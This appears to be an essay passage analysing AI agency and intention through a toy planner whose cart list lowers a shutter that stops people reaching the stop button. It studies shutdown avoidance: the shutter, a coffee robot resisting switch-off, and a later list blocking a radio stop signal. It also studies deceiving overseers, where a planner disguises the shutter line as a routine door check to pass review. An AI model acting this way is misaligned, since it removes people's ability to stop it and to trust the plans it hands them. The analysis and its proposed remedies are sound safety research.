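In the second row, the shutter only does harm, since the plain list would have succeeded every time. In the last row, people stop half of all runs and the cart does nothing to keep them away, although a planner with that information would have added the line.

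The shutter protects the delivery only against the kind of stop the planner knew about. Suppose someone fits the cart with a radio stop switch after planning, and people use it on 20 per cent of runs. The shutter still comes down, but the radio switch works anyway, and the probability of delivery is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A closed-loop system that pursued delivery might look for a way round the new switch, but the cart has no rule that could change in response to it.

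### Incentives to control an outcome

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a name to what the planner has here. An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ exists if a decision-maker can affect its utility by influencing $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is a decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

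Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the decision-maker observes. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while everything else followed from the decision actually made.

The definition also applies to the cart, which is not one of the paper's examples. If the cart follows the list with the shutter, but people stop it as often as they would have under the plain list, the shutter still catches the load 5 per cent of the time and the probability of delivery is 0.76. This differs from 0.95, so the planner has an incentive to control whether people stop the cart.

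A planner can have this incentive without acting on it. If people would stop only 4 per cent of runs, the plain list is better, with a success rate of 0.96. But if the planner could prevent the stops without the risk from the shutter, the rate would be 1.00, so it still has an incentive to prevent them. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that a possible human override lowers the expected attainment of almost any goal that a capable agent treats as settled, but concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

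Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal graph allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. The shutter also darkens the aisle, so every optimal list makes the aisle dark. But there is no incentive to control the darkness, because it has no effect on the delivery.

The graph also suggests a remedy. In one of their examples, a system that recommends posts is rewarded for clicks, so it has an incentive to change users' opinions to get more of them. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions. Similarly, the warehouse could score each list by how often it would succeed if nobody intervened. The plain list would then score 1.00 and the list that lowers the shutter 0.95, so the planner would leave the shutter up. It might still lower the shutter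 for another reason, such as keeping out forklifts, because removing an incentive to control something doesn't prevent side effects on it.

They also define a *response incentive*, which exists on a variable if every optimal policy responds to it. They suggest that designers may want an AI system to have this incentive on its shutdown button, so that it shuts down when asked. But a system can also respond by preventing the interruption. If the planner learns before each run whether anyone will try to stop the cart, and its score depends only on delivery, it lowers the shutter only on the runs where someone will. The probability of delivery rises to 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.99. Designers who want the cart to stop on request have to reward stopping on request. Neither incentive can exist for the executor, because it makes no decision.

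### Whose intention the shutter line expresses

An agent can have an incentive to influence something without intending to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention relative to an agent's beliefs and values, which they represent as probabilities over causal models and a utility for each outcome. Roughly, an agent that does $a$ intends to affect a variable if some alternative would be at least as good once that variable was guaranteed to turn out as it would under $a$. Because an agent can act for several reasons at once, the definition also allows a set of variables, as long as no smaller set would be enough.

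For the planner, $a$ is the list with the shutter, which succeeds with probability 0.95, and the alternative is the plain list. The table shows how well the plain list would do if one thing at a time were guaranteed.

| What we guarantee under the plain list | Probability of delivery | Does the planner intend to affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops the cart | 1.00 | Yes |
| The box arrives as often as with the shutter | 0.95 | Yes |
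| The load gets caught as often as with the shutter | 0.76 | No |
| The aisle is dark | 0.80 | No |

The third row shows how intention differs from an incentive. The planner has an instrumental control incentive on whether the load gets caught, because this affects delivery, but it doesn't lower the shutter in order to catch the load.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on this definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In one of their examples, a robot fetching coffee resists attempts to switch it off on the way. Under their definition, the robot intends to stay on as a means to getting the coffee. They also restrict intention to the circumstances in which the agent makes a difference. On four runs out of five, nobody would have stopped the cart anyway, so on those runs the planner doesn't intentionally cause it to keep going. They argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition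 of intending a particular outcome can wrongly attribute to an agent the intention to bring about things it knows it can't influence.

The executor has no such intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended only if the agent could have done something else, so someone with epilepsy doesn't intend a seizure. The motor controller can only copy the next line, and it has no beliefs about people or buttons.

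The intention therefore belongs to the planner at the time of planning, and neither definition requires the planner to keep running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner base intended outcomes on what an agent believes before it acts, while Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent chooses a whole policy, including its later actions. Suppose Mr Jones bolts a cover over the garden tap so that his neighbour can't turn off the sprinkler. The cover still stops the neighbour while Mr Jones is asleep, as he intended, but we wouldn't attribute a separate intention to the cover.

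But we can't tell from the list alone what the planner intended. Suppose a second planner has information that forklifts block the aisle on 20 per cent of runs and that the shutter keeps them out, but has none about the stop button. It writes the same line and expects the same gain. The shutter keeps people from the button just as effectively, but this planner doesn't intend it to. Both papers discuss a similar case, in which a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running him over.

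Someone who runs the list may share the planner's intention or merely deserve some of the blame. An operator who sees the shutter line and keeps it so that nobody can stop the cart intends what the planner intended. An operator who never reads the list doesn't, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *degree of blameworthiness* can still be above zero. When the alternative costs more than the action taken, the degree relative to that alternative is

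$$\delta\times\frac{N-c}{N},$$

where $\delta$ is how much more likely the action made the bad outcome, $c$ is the extra cost of the alternative, and a larger $N$ gives less weight to cost. Let the bad outcome be that someone tries to stop the cart and can't. Running the list as written makes this 0.20 more likely than reading it and deleting the line. If reading it has an extra cost of 1 and $N$ is 10, the degree is 0.18. The probabilities can be the ones the operator should have had, just as a doctor who never read a warning about a drug's side effects can be to blame for them.

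### Testing for intention

If the planner still exists, an observer can test for its intentions without knowing what it believes. Ward and colleagues treat a system as a *policy oracle*, which receives a description of an intervention and returns a policy. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the policy changes. If it does, the system intended that outcome, or a set of outcomes that includes it. They prove that this test agrees with their belief-based definition if the system is optimal under every intervention and prefers one policy to another only when the first is strictly better.

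We can use the test to tell the two planners apart. If we tell them that nobody will try to stop the cart, only the first removes the shutter line. If we tell them instead that there are no forklifts about, only the second does. Testing the executor shows no such difference, because once the list is final, the shutter comes down even if we send everyone home and park all the forklifts.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to a system that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it directly in front of the player, the system ignored it and still went to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another system, trained with coins in many places, changed course when the coin was moved.

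The test can mislead when applied to language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have changed how the model weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

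The same problem could affect a language model that plans for the cart. Telling the model that nobody will press the stop button also reminds it that the button exists, and it might remove the shutter line because people ought to be able to reach the button. A useful control would be to tell the model that people press the button on one run in five. If the model removes the line in that case too, the reminder may be the cause.

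After an accident, investigators may have only a record of what happened. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a retrospective analysis for systems that have caused harm, which uses numerical measures of agency and intention and a procedure for generating counterfactual scenarios. For a fixed plan, investigators would have to run the planner on those scenarios. If they have kept only the plan's list of actions, they can find out what the shutter did but not why the planner included it.

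### What a planner must know and a list need not

A planner that gives good answers in many different scenarios must contain a good deal of information about the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this claim. The result covers agents that are told what has changed in their environment and must choose well without further training, like a planner that is told about an intervention before it writes a plan. If an agent comes close to the best possible result under a large enough set of changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from its choices. For an optimal agent, the model is exact, except in finely balanced environments.

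The proof uses the points at which the agent's decision switches. We can do something similar with the cart by asking the planner for a list at many values of $s$, the probability that people will stop the cart. An optimal planner adds the shutter line when $s$ is above 0.05 and leaves it out when $s$ is below. From this switching point we can work out how often the shutter catches the load, without asking the planner directly. If the planner only comes within 0.02 of the best success rate, the switch could happen anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, so our estimate is less precise.

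An observer can't answer these questions from a finished list. If they know that the planner maximised deliveries, they can infer from the shutter line that it rated stops at least as likely as a caught load. But the planner would have written the same line whether it put the chance of people stopping a run at 6 per cent or 60.

A list also doesn't adapt well enough for the theorem to apply. If the shutter develops a fault and catches the load 60 per cent of the time, the list with the shutter succeeds with probability 0.40, while the plain list would still succeed with probability 0.80. An updated planner would switch to the plain list.

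Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the shutter either, because it applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment on which the utility depends, such as predicting a patient's risk. Richens and Everitt expected it to extend further, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later result for decisions that do affect the environment. The 2026 paper also shows how a planner can cope without being told what has changed, by tracking how likely each possible change is alongside its beliefs about the present state.

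Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. A goal of depth $n$ has up to $n$ steps to complete in order. The agent must achieve every goal up to that depth with a probability at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

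$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Whichever goal the agent starts to pursue is probably the easier one, and a series of such choices narrows down $P$. If an event has a probability of 0.05 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.046 at depth 50 and 0.015 at depth 500. A quite capable agent can therefore still have a poor model of rare events.

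The proof assumes that the world is finite, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can observe all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't observe everything. Richens and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error.

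They prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need such a model. A list has even less need of one, because it takes no goal as input and so produces the same moves whatever the goal. They also criticise an older theorem, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", because it would count even a policy that always gives the same action as a model. The cart's list is close to that case. It records one result of using a model, which the planner could have deleted as soon as it finished writing the list.

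### The dispute over AI that outputs plans

The safety of AI systems that only output plans was in dispute before these theorems. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that a powerful AI could work as a tool, like Google Maps. It would calculate the best plan, show the user its likely consequences, and leave the decision to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at that institute, disagreed in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012). He argued that drivers can judge a route by its travel time, but a much more ambitious plan has more consequences than anyone can read through. To report the ones that matter, the AI would have to know what people care about, which is much of the original problem.

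In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a powerful enough search can find a solution that satisfies the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, and that the search itself may start to involve planning, for example to obtain more computing power. In one of his examples, an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator without a capacitor, and it produced a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers.

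For the cart, a stronger search is enough to produce the shutter line, even with the same goal and executor. Suppose one candidate list in 10,000 includes the shutter, and the planner draws lists at random and keeps the best. Its chance of finding a list with the shutter is about 1 per cent if it examines 100 lists and over 99.99 per cent if it examines 100,000.

Eric Drexler is more optimistic in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he treats plans as products of bounded services. Such a service works on a defined task with limited time and resources and returns a proposal, which other services can criticise and people can reject. A route-finding service might model the floor but not the staff. Nobody stops the cart in that model, so the service would rank the plain list above the list with the shutter, however many lists it examined.

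Human review can create an incentive to disguise the shutter line, though. Suppose reviewers reject half of all lists with an obvious shutter line, and the planner's score counts a rejected list as a failed delivery. The obvious version now scores 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, which is worse than the plain list. If a version that disguises the shutter line as a routine door check always passes review and delivers 94 per cent of the time, it scores 0.94 and the planner chooses it.

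Drexler argues that advice can be optimised for its results without being optimised to win acceptance. Here, that would mean scoring each list as if the reviewers had already accepted it. The obvious version then scores 0.95 and beats the disguised one, so the reviewers see the shutter line, though they still have to recognise what it does. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could check plans using a world model extracted from a capable agent, but such a model may be least accurate about rare events, which can matter most for safety.

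I find Drexler's case convincing when people can specify and inspect a planner's task and score. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's concern still applies to tasks too broad for that, because a planner can't ignore people's reactions if its task is to plan around them.

We can't use definitions of agency to predict how often either situation will arise or whether reviewers will recognise a harmful plan, but they can help us answer narrower questions, such as whether the cart will adapt to a new radio switch, or whether the planner would have left out the shutter if it had expected no interruptions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that we can discuss AI systems that cause catastrophes without using the concept of agency.

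It also leaves open the possibility that many interacting systems could together form an agentic planner even if none of them is one alone. Something similar could arise by accident in a warehouse where software records every failed delivery and its reason, then automatically reruns the planner with the updated record. The first use of the radio switch stops the cart, but a later list may include a step that blocks the radio signal, even though the cart still only follows its list.
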